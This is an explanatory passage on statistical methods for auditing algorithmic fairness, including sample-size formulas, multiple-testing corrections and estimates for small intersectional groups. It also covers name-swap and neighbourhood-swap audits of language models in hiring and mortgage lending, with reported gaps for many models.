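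Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that even the best possible model will often perform differently across groups. Suppose a model is right about 95% of clear-cut applications and 60% of borderline ones in either group. If 80% of Group A's applications are clear-cut but only 40% of Group B's are, its accuracy is 88% for Group A and 74% for Group B. A tester can check whether the mix of applications explains the gap by reweighting Group B's results to match Group A's mix, which in this example closes the gap. Pfohl and colleagues recommend such weighted comparisons alongside the ordinary ones. However, the adjustment could hide the effect of lenders having turned away Group B's members in the past, which may be why more of their applications are borderline.

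They also warn about data that leave people out, which is a serious problem in lending. The table above shows how many refused applicants would have repaid, but a real bank never observes this. It can only estimate its false denial rate, for instance from how refused applicants fared with other lenders.

In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite checklist of fairness criteria and still violate another one. But their definition of a criterion covers almost any numerical comparison between the groups, including many that nobody would consider a matter of justice. They also show that the largest possible remaining violation shrinks as testers add well-chosen criteria, so a longer checklist is still useful.

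None of these results establishes which measure to use. For food benefits, the false denial rate should naturally come first, because a wrongful denial harms the applicant most. The choice is harder for a mortgage, because a borrower who is wrongly approved can default and lose her home.

### How many people a comparison needs

Looking at groups separately leaves fewer people in each comparison, and chance differences become larger. For two separate groups with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ that differ by *d*, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

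*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *d*²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power). A tester needs about 9,800 people per group to detect a difference between approval rates of 49% and 51%. Around the same rate, detecting a 10-point gap requires only about 390 people per group, while a 1-point gap requires about 39,000.

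The same formula gives the smallest difference a study could reliably detect. With 250 people per group and approval rates near 50%, that difference is about 12 percentage points. A bank that runs a test of that size and finds no significant gap hasn't shown that its model is fair, since the model could easily be approving one group at a rate 5 points lower.

Random sampling requires more people when one group is small. If a group makes up 10% of applicants, a tester needs a random sample of about 54,500 people to detect the 2-point gap, compared with 19,600 if the two groups are the same size. Paired designs, which the next section covers, can detect the gap with far fewer cases because they compare each application with a copy of itself.

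Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a model treats 26 groups identically and a tester runs an independent test on each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes false alarms rare, but the tests then miss many real gaps.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that a tester flags. Each group's p-value measures how surprising its result would be if there were no gap. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own cut-off. With five groups and a 5% limit, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The tester finds the last p-value at or below its cut-off, then flags that group and every group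 ranked before it. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.018, 0.045, 0.20 and 0.60, the procedure flags two groups. Bonferroni's correction would flag one, and a tester who made no correction would flag three.

People belong to several groups at once, so the tests are often not independent. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, showed that the procedure still works for overlapping groups when samples are large and the outcome is a yes or no, such as approval. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, applied it to each set of 15 comparisons in a mortgage audit. They found no significant gap for Hispanic neighbourhoods in Georgia for one model, but they advise caution about that comparison, which had only 57 pairs of applications.

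A tester can also decide in advance how large a gap matters. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates audits that flag a group only when its gap exceeds a set tolerance. This avoids flagging trivial differences in very large samples, but it doesn't make real gaps easier to detect in very small ones. The simulation divides 1,000 observations among 26 groups, or about 38 each. Even when a group of 38 is compared with a known approval rate of 50%, the smallest gap a test can reliably detect is about 23 points, before any correction.

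### Small and overlapping groups

Testers have to check small groups, such as Black women, because checking race and sex separately can miss differences between them. Suppose a model approves 90% of white women and Black men but 70% of white men and Black women, and the four groups are the same size. The approval rate is 80% for each race and 80% for each sex, so neither check shows the 20-point gap. Groups defined by a combination of traits are called intersectional, after the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on discrimination against Black women.

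Groups shrink quickly as testers combine traits such as sex, age and race. Herlihy and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 records from American hospital data on diabetes patients. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80 and only 6 were both over 80 and Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race, 8 had fewer than ten patients. Testers often drop groups this small or merge them into "other", which can hide the harm they are looking for.

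Some testers report the score of the lowest-scoring group instead of the average. In the mortgage example at the start of this section, that would favour the old model (70%) over the new one (60%). But the lowest score is often low by chance. If a model is 80% accurate for each of twenty groups and a tester samples 25 people from each, the lowest score will be about 64% on average. Testers therefore need to report the number of groups and a confidence interval (a range that reflects the uncertainty from sampling) alongside the lowest score.

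Other summaries of the gaps have the same problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that many common ones overstate the true differences between groups. On one real dataset, disparities that were significant under the usual measures were no longer significant after a correction. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) give a simple version of the correction, which subtracts the average variance due to sampling from the variance of the groups' scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the typical sampling error is 8, the corrected variance is 100 − 64 = 36, so the true spread is about 6 points.

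Testers can get better estimates for small groups by also using data from larger ones. One method, empirical Bayes, moves each group's score towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group is small. Suppose a model is 80% accurate overall and groups' true scores typically vary by 6 points. If the model is right about 3 of 6 patients in one group, the method estimates its accuracy for that group at about 76%, not 50%. If the model is right about 300 of 600 patients, the estimate is about 52%.

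Herlihy and colleagues developed a more flexible method, structured regression. To estimate a model's performance for Hispanic women over 80, it also uses results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80, along with facts such as how often patients had recently been in hospital. It can still give the group its own adjustment if the data support one. To test it, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and compared each estimate with the true value. Structured regression and empirical Bayes were both much more accurate than scoring each group alone, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression's confidence intervals were also up to 20% narrower and still reliable. An earlier method, from *Model-based metrics* (2021), gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

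Borrowing data from other groups to estimate a model's accuracy for a small group can hide discrimination. If the model is right about only half of Hispanic women over 80, but the data include just six of them, the thousands of other patients will pull the estimate for these women close to normal. Even with structured regression, Herlihy and colleagues could not detect differences in false denial rates between groups in the diabetes data. They concluded that the samples were too small, not that the model treated everyone equally.

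A bank or employer testing an LLM can write as many applications as it likes, whereas a hospital can't create more Hispanic women over 80 for its test set. In an audit of LLMs that rated job candidates, described by Knowledge at Wharton, Prasanna Tambe and colleagues found the adverse impact ratio too imprecise to support strong conclusions. They turned to experiments that changed only the names and pronouns in each candidate's materials.

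## Paired-application experiments in hiring

In a paired-application audit, also called a correspondence audit, researchers change only the name on an application. Social scientists and government agencies had used this method on human decision-makers for about fifty years before anyone tried it on a language model.

### Tests of human employers

Ordinary hiring records rarely show whether an employer discriminates, because the employer may have seen differences between applicants that the researcher can't see. Some researchers have instead sent pairs of trained actors to interview for the same job. But no two people are identical, the actors know the purpose of the study, and training them is expensive.

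Written applications avoid these problems. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctively Black and white names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but not recognised as Black by many of the people they asked.

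Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black-sounding names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer résumés that differed in experience and education, because an employer would notice the same career under two names. They assigned the names at random, so any résumé was as likely to have a Black name as a white one, and the other differences averaged out across thousands of résumés. The name was the only systematic difference between the two groups, so it must have caused the gap in callbacks.

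Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment with more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25%. The fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often on average because some companies' preference for men offset others' preference for women.

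### Adapting the method to language models

With an LLM, a tester can submit exactly the same application twice, because the model doesn't remember the first copy when it reads the second in a separate conversation. The procedure is:

1. Write or collect job ads and applications.
2. Choose several names for each group, and check that the model links them to the intended group.
3. Make copies of each application that differ only in the name and, if necessary, the pronouns.
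4. Submit each copy separately with the same instructions.
5. Compare the decisions within each pair.

Since the paired applications are identical except for the name, a difference in qualifications can't explain a difference in results. A tester who changes anything else loses some of this advantage. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by between 1% and 2.8%. But the researchers also described the two versions differently, to mimic how people often write about men and women, calling one woman an "understanding" professional and her male counterpart a "technical" one.

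The researchers then gave both versions of 300 of the résumés the same description. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the model was told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it was told to act as a senior HR expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

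### Results for fourteen models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on language models. The researchers wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real ads for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers prompted fourteen models to act as an HR manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. They turned off the random variation normally present in the models' answers.

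The test for gender bias compared men with women of the same race in 48,048 pairs, using thirteen of the models. In the table below, a positive gap means the models favoured white or male candidates, and a negative gap means they favoured Black or female candidates.

| Model | White–Black gap, pp (95% confidence interval) | Pairs where only the white candidate got a yes | Pairs where only the Black candidate got a yes | Male–female gap, pp |
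|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | 926 | 1,016 | −0.03 |
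| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | 786 | 881 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |
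| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white and male candidates, and none of the later models favoured either group. Nine of the later models favoured Black candidates, though the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for fourteen tests. The other four showed no detectable racial gap. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women, and the other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no detectable gap.

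GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is practically the same size as the human gap of 2.1 points in the main estimate by Kline and colleagues. Gao and colleagues write that the model's gap is larger, but they give the human gap as 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation. The two gaps have different implications for applicants because GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, rejecting about 10% of Black candidates and 8% of white ones, while the human employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants.

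### Why only the discordant pairs matter

A discordant pair is one in which the two candidates get different decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 of them, and treated both candidates alike in the other 22,628 pairs. If both candidates get a yes, the pair adds one to each group's total, which leaves the gap unchanged. If both get a no, it adds nothing to either. So the gap depends only on *b*, the number of pairs in which only the white candidate got a yes, and *c*, the number in which only the Black candidate did:

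gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ number of pairs = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 of the 1,396 would favour the white candidate. Chance would typically move that number by about 19 in either direction. The actual number was 255 higher. McNemar's test turns this comparison into a single statistic:

McNemar statistic = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

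The 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. If race made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 186 is very strong evidence of a gap. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true here because four pairs share each job ad. Gao and colleagues therefore calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole ads, which didn't change their conclusions.

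Pairing also makes a test much cheaper. If *s* is the share of pairs that are discordant and *d* is the gap, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × (*s* − *d*²) ÷ *d*²

GPT-4o-mini answered yes for about half the candidates and gave different answers within 3.8% of the pairs. At those rates, a tester needs about 730 pairs to detect a gap of 2 percentage points between two groups' yes rates, compared with about 9,800 people per group without pairing.

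Names can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap is zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total, but these were split nearly evenly between those favouring the white candidate and those favouring the Black candidate. Perhaps the model favours white names for some jobs and Black names for others, much as some companies in the human experiment favoured men and others favoured women. Or the answers may be unstable, since identical requests can return different outputs. To find out, a tester can submit some applications twice without changes and count how often the decision flips. Keita and colleagues included a small check of this kind.

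### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gao and colleagues invented their candidates, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, including Prasanna Tambe, 2024) used real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. The team gave GPT-3.5 the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants and had it rate each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

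The researchers first calculated adverse impact ratios, which depended on the lowest rating that counted as success. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only a 5 counted, worse if a 4 was enough, and nearly the same if a 3 was enough. Even a precise ratio couldn't have shown whether the model was biased or one group was better qualified.

The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four races. They changed the names, titles and pronouns, and removed details that might contradict them, such as a mention of a husband. When they asked the models to identify each applicant's race and sex, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.

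All eight models tested rated women slightly higher than men, and most rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than white ones. The differences were no more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers later expanded the study to 11 models and found the same pattern, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination.

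The claim that bias changed direction after 2023 rests on one model doing one task. GPT-3.5 favoured white men in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but it favoured women and minority applicants in the study of teaching jobs. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and their tasks differed. Claude 2, another model from 2023, also favoured women in the teaching study.

Gao and colleagues also report that models that favour Black candidates tend to favour women, and suggest that the same training causes both. This pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo too. The correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the thirteen models in their table, but roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

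Earlier audits had produced conflicting results. Gaebler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 70 decision scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, which found disparities similar to their own. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Haim, Salinas and Nyarko found the opposite when they asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, such as how to negotiate the price of a car. The advice was worse for names associated with women and racial minorities, and worst for names associated with Black women.

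Most hiring studies since then have found that models favor women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. It also describes JobFair, a test in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one of three industries, and GPT-3.5 in all three.

The direction of the bias can also depend on which decision the model makes. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as better qualified, but recommended paying her less. An employer who tested only the hiring decision would conclude that the model favours women, and could then underpay them by following its pay recommendations. The format of the question, the order of the candidates and the amount of realistic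 detail can also change the results, as a later section explains.

### Gaps that favour minority applicants

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex. Kline and colleagues explain that an employer engages in disparate treatment if its decision to contact an applicant depends on perceived race or sex. That standard applies whichever group benefits. If an employer uses Llama-3.1-8B to choose whom to interview, a white applicant who loses an interview because of his name has been treated unequally, just as a Black applicant would be with GPT-3.5-turbo.

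The four-fifths rule, which flags ratios below 0.8, would usually miss this. Llama-3.1-8B selected about 42% of candidates, so its 3-point gap gives an adverse impact ratio of about 0.93, which passes easily. Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap is an exception, because the model selected roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79, which narrowly fails.

A model that favours Black applicants would probably be a poor remedy for discrimination elsewhere in hiring, even though several of the gaps are close in size to the human gap in the other direction. Human discrimination is concentrated in certain companies, whereas a model gives the same advantage wherever an employer uses it. It would overcompensate at companies that treat applicants equally and do too little at the worst ones. It might not help at all if a recruiter makes the final decision and ignores the model. The advantage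 may also go mainly to people with distinctively Black names, which many Black Americans don't have.

Nobody has shown why the gaps reversed. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the teaching study, Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they trained the models to be less biased. Gao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and think GPT-5.4-mini's lack of a detectable gap may mean the training has improved. Neither study tested its explanation. Doing so would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

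Kline and colleagues consider it unclear whether an audit of this kind would be enough to win a discrimination case, but they think the evidence could help regulators decide whom to investigate. It could also help plaintiffs in cases such as the class action against Workday, which makes screening software.

### What a name signals besides race

The most common objection to these experiments is that a name signals more than race. An employer who sees "Lakisha Washington" may also make assumptions about her family's income and education, so a gap in callbacks could reflect prejudice about class.

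Class is unlikely to explain most of the racial gap in callbacks. If it did, Black-sounding names that are more common in educated families should get more callbacks than other Black-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records, which include the mother's education, and found little relationship between her education and callbacks. Kline and colleagues compared individual names within each race and sex and could not detect any difference in how often employers responded to them. These comparisons are less precise than the comparison between races, so they don't rule out a small effect of class.

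These checks were on human employers, and language models might respond to names differently. For example, a model may react to how familiar a name is. Models break rare names into more fragments than common ones, and Keita and colleagues cite evidence that this can affect the results. A tester could compare individual names within each group, as Kline and colleagues did, but Gao and colleagues don't report such a comparison. A tester could also add white-sounding names that are common in poor families. If applications with these names do as badly as those with Black-sounding names, class is a likely explanation.

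Class is a less persuasive explanation when the gap favours Black candidates, because the models would have to favour names they associate with poorer families. This is possible but would be odd.

The reason a model rejects a name also matters less to the applicant than to the researcher. If a model rejects Lakisha Washington because her name is rare, she still loses the interview over a name that is much more common among Black women than white women. An employer can recognize this problem without knowing the reason, but may need to know the reason to fix it.

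A more serious limitation is that the rest of the application also contains proxies for race and sex. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teaching applications, the adverse impact ratios barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict both quite accurately from what was left, such as previous jobs and ways of speaking.

An employer could hide every name, pass a name-swap test and still have large differences in selection rates between groups. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real applications with the names removed. The adverse impact ratio for the racial group that each model selected least often ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model, and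 real differences in qualifications could explain some of the gap. A name-swap test would not have detected this gap, because the models never saw a name.

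## Paired-application experiments in mortgage lending

Researchers who test mortgage models can start from real applications, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires American lenders to report them, whereas those who test hiring models usually have to invent candidates. The latest HMDA release, announced by FFIEC (2026), a council of federal financial regulators, contains 2025 data from 4,782 lenders.

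Congress passed the act in 1975, partly to show whether lenders were serving their local communities. In 1989 it made lenders report applications as well as loans, along with each applicant's race, sex and income, which made the data useful for finding discrimination. A record also gives the loan amount, the home's value and neighbourhood, the lender's decision, and the interest rate or the reasons for refusal. It includes two ratios that lenders rely on: the applicant's monthly debts divided by monthly income, and the loan divided by the home's value.

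According to CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2018), the agency protects borrowers' privacy by removing credit scores, addresses, dates and the result from the lender's underwriting software from the public version of the data. It also makes some of the remaining values less precise, so a loan of $334,000 appears as $335,000. The missing credit score matters most because it is a standard measure of how reliably someone repays debts. A researcher who wants to give an LLM a real application has to make up a score or leave it out.

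### Real applications with the race changed

In the August 2025 version of their study, Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each by assigning an invented credit score of 640 (fair), 715 (about average) or 790 (very good) and listing the applicant as either Black or white. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, their baseline model, whether to approve each of the resulting 6,000 applications and which of fifteen interest rates to offer, from 3% to 10%.

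GPT-4 Turbo approved 96% of the white applicants and 87% of the Black applicants, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also offered Black applicants interest rates that were 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher on average, for example 6.85% instead of 6.5%.

The gaps were larger for riskier loans. For applicants with a credit score of 654, Bowen and colleagues estimate an approval gap of 13.3 percentage points and an interest rate gap of 47 basis points. On a loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about an extra $35,700 over thirty years.

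The racial gap in approvals was wider for riskier applicants partly because GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly all of the safest applications, which left little room for a gap among them. An analysis in the paper's appendix accounts for this ceiling by using the odds of approval. Listing the applicant as Black cut those odds by about 70%, and the effect barely varied with the applicant's debts or the size of the loan relative to the home's value. But the racial gap in interest rates, which the ceiling doesn't affect, also widened for riskier applicants.

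The researchers gave the same applications to seven other models. All eight charged Black applicants more, but their approvals varied.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Extra interest for Black applicants, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 35 |
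| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 24 |

The figures for Claude 3 Opus leave out the applications it didn't answer. With up to ten attempts at each, it answered nearly all the applications from white applicants but only 74% of the applications from Black applicants. Its longer replies often included objections to the inclusion of race. A bank using this model would have to handle about a quarter of its Black applicants' applications some other way, and a test that counted only approvals and refusals would miss this.

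All eight models date from 2023 or early 2024 and are now several generations old. Results can also change within months. When Bowen and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 Turbo experiment in July 2024, three months after the first run, the approval gap was 13.5 percentage points.

The study also tested other traits on GPT-4 Turbo. Interest rates were about 17 basis points higher for Hispanic applicants than for white applicants, and 17 basis points higher for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds. The study found no significant difference between men and women.

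### Why the study has two headline figures

Bowen and colleagues also express the approval gap in credit-score points. They ask how far an applicant's score would have to fall to do as much damage as being listed as Black:

credit-score equivalent = racial gap ÷ effect of one credit-score point

A 61-point rise in credit score increased GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so the racial gap of 8.5 percentage points in approval rates is equivalent to about 120 credit-score points (8.5 ÷ (4.3 ÷ 61)). *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) led with that figure for GPT-4 Turbo, its baseline model. The 2025 version leads with 52 points, which is the average across models, so the two figures don't conflict. Bowen and colleagues' slides for a January 2026 conference still give 120 for GPT-4 Turbo.

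Individual models vary widely around the average. The paper's estimates imply an equivalent of about zero for GPT-4 and 67 points for the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a lower equivalent than GPT-4 Turbo, even though its approval gap was nearly four times as large, because its approvals depended far more on credit scores. A high equivalent can mean that race has a large effect on a model's decisions or that credit scores have a small one.

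Even for GPT-4 Turbo, the 120-point figure is a rough average, because credit scores affected its approvals of Black applicants much more than its approvals of white applicants. By the paper's estimates, a Black applicant with an average score would need about 77 more points to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant with an average score. For the white applicant's chance to fall to the Black applicant's, the white applicant's score would have to drop by about 270 points, but the scores in the experiment span only 150. The gaps themselves, 8.5 percentage points and 35 basis points, are safer to quote.

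### Names and cities

A lender is unlikely to tell a model the applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested applications that gave a name instead of stating race. They used names that more than 80% of survey respondents had perceived as Black or as white. GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with Black names 1.3 percentage points less often than those with white names and set their interest rates 10 basis points higher.

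Another experiment varied the applicant's city, using the cities in each state with the largest and smallest share of Black residents. The interest rate gap was 6 basis points, and the approval gap was too small to distinguish from chance. A city is a weak signal of race in much of the country. In Georgia, the two cities were 92% and 10% Black, but in Montana both were about 1% Black. The national average may therefore understate the effect in places like Atlanta's suburbs.

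### Comparison with real lenders

A lender could defend a higher interest rate by arguing that the borrower is riskier. To examine this, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 HMDA loans to records from Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages. These records include the borrowers' real credit scores and whether they later fell behind on their payments.

When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates in a similar pattern to real lenders'. Its rates predicted missed payments better than the lenders' rates did, but added nothing detectable to what the credit score alone predicted. The model suggested rates that were 30 basis points higher on average for Black borrowers, but only about 5 higher after the researchers controlled for credit score and the two ratios. That remaining difference could be due to chance. Real lenders' rates showed the same pattern. When the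 prompt included the borrower's race, the model's rates for Black borrowers were 43 basis points higher even after these controls.

Bowen and colleagues conclude that the extra interest doesn't reflect real risk, but their evidence is fairly weak. About 10% of borrowers fell behind, and the estimated difference for Black borrowers was 1 percentage point, which isn't statistically significant. The margin of error was about 8 points either way, so the true difference could be large in either direction. The sample also leaves out everyone whom lenders refused. A bank that charges someone more because she is Black is engaging in disparate treatment whether or not Black borrowers default more often.

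### Changing only the neighbourhood

Agarwal and colleagues left out credit scores. They used applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all for homes in neighbourhoods where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. They then copied each application, substituting the details of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The copy differed only in the percentage of minority residents and the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area, which had to match the original within 10%.

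The experiment used 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications across California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. The researchers gave them to four small open-weight models, one of which, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, had extra training on financial text. They compared the decisions within each pair using McNemar's test.

Llama-3.1-8B refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often for all three groups in all five states. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the original, minority-neighbourhood applications and 34.0% of the copies, a gap of 20.6 percentage points when calculated from unrounded rates. Llama-3.1-8B's average gap was 12.0 points, compared with 8.8 for Llama-Open-Finance-8B, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B.

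Most of these gaps are much larger than the ones Bowen and colleagues found with names and cities, and the design may explain much of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues describe the neighbourhood as a proxy for race, but their prompt states its minority percentage, which is closer to naming the applicant's race than to giving an address. A bank has little reason to put this number in a prompt and could delete it.

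Lenders had refused all of the applications, so many were probably weak or borderline, and Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps in such cases. The results therefore don't show how the models would treat a typical applicant. When a model refused the original application and approved the copy, only the approval differed from the real lender's decision, so the gap could reflect leniency towards white neighbourhoods as much as harshness towards others.

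The applications also left out credit scores, savings and employment history, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a complete file, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. The small difference in neighbourhood income could account for some of the gap as well. A cleaner test would change only the minority percentage.

Lenders are more likely to use larger models than these. The researchers also wrote their prompts in a chat format that three of the models weren't trained on, which could have changed the results. The experiment is good evidence that these models respond to a stated minority percentage, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gap would be at a bank.

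### The reasons for a refusal

Agarwal and colleagues also asked the models for the reasons behind each refusal, which earlier audits of LLM lending had ignored. The models chose from the nine codes in the HMDA data, such as debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral and "other". The researchers compared the reasons only for pairs in which a model refused both versions.

The models usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version. Even Mistral-7B did so, though its decisions showed almost no gap. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original application and 2.56 for the copy. It cited "other" in 51% of the originals and 8% of the copies. These percentages come from only about 78 pairs, but Mistral-7B cited "other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 11 of the 15 combinations of state and group.

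A rejected applicant needs to know the reason so she can decide what to do next. If the bank tells her that her debts are too high, she can pay off her car loan and reapply. If it says the home isn't worth enough, she can challenge the appraisal or make a larger down payment. If it says "other", she has nothing to fix or dispute. Federal credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that an unexplained "other" comes close to breaking them.

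In Georgia, Llama-Open-Finance-8B gave credit history as a reason in 53% of its refusals for Black neighbourhoods, compared with 46% for the white-neighbourhood copies. The prompt contained no credit history, so the reason was baseless in both cases. An applicant who believed this explanation might spend months repairing a credit record that had nothing wrong with it.

The models' reasons also had little in common with the real lenders' reasons. The researchers measured the overlap by dividing the number of reasons the model and lender shared by the total number of different reasons they gave. If the lender cites only debt and the model cites debt, collateral and "other", the overlap is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40.

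Real lenders' reasons are an imperfect standard. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which found that lenders also gave "other" as a reason more often to applicants of colour than to comparable white applicants. But lenders can explain "other" in a text box, although the CFPB removes these explanations from the public data. The models could answer only with code numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have given a useful explanation if asked.

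### Telling a model to be unbiased

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Bowen and colleagues repeated their main experiment with the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared, and its interest-rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14. The average rate fell for both groups, by about 11 basis points for white applicants and 32 for Black applicants.

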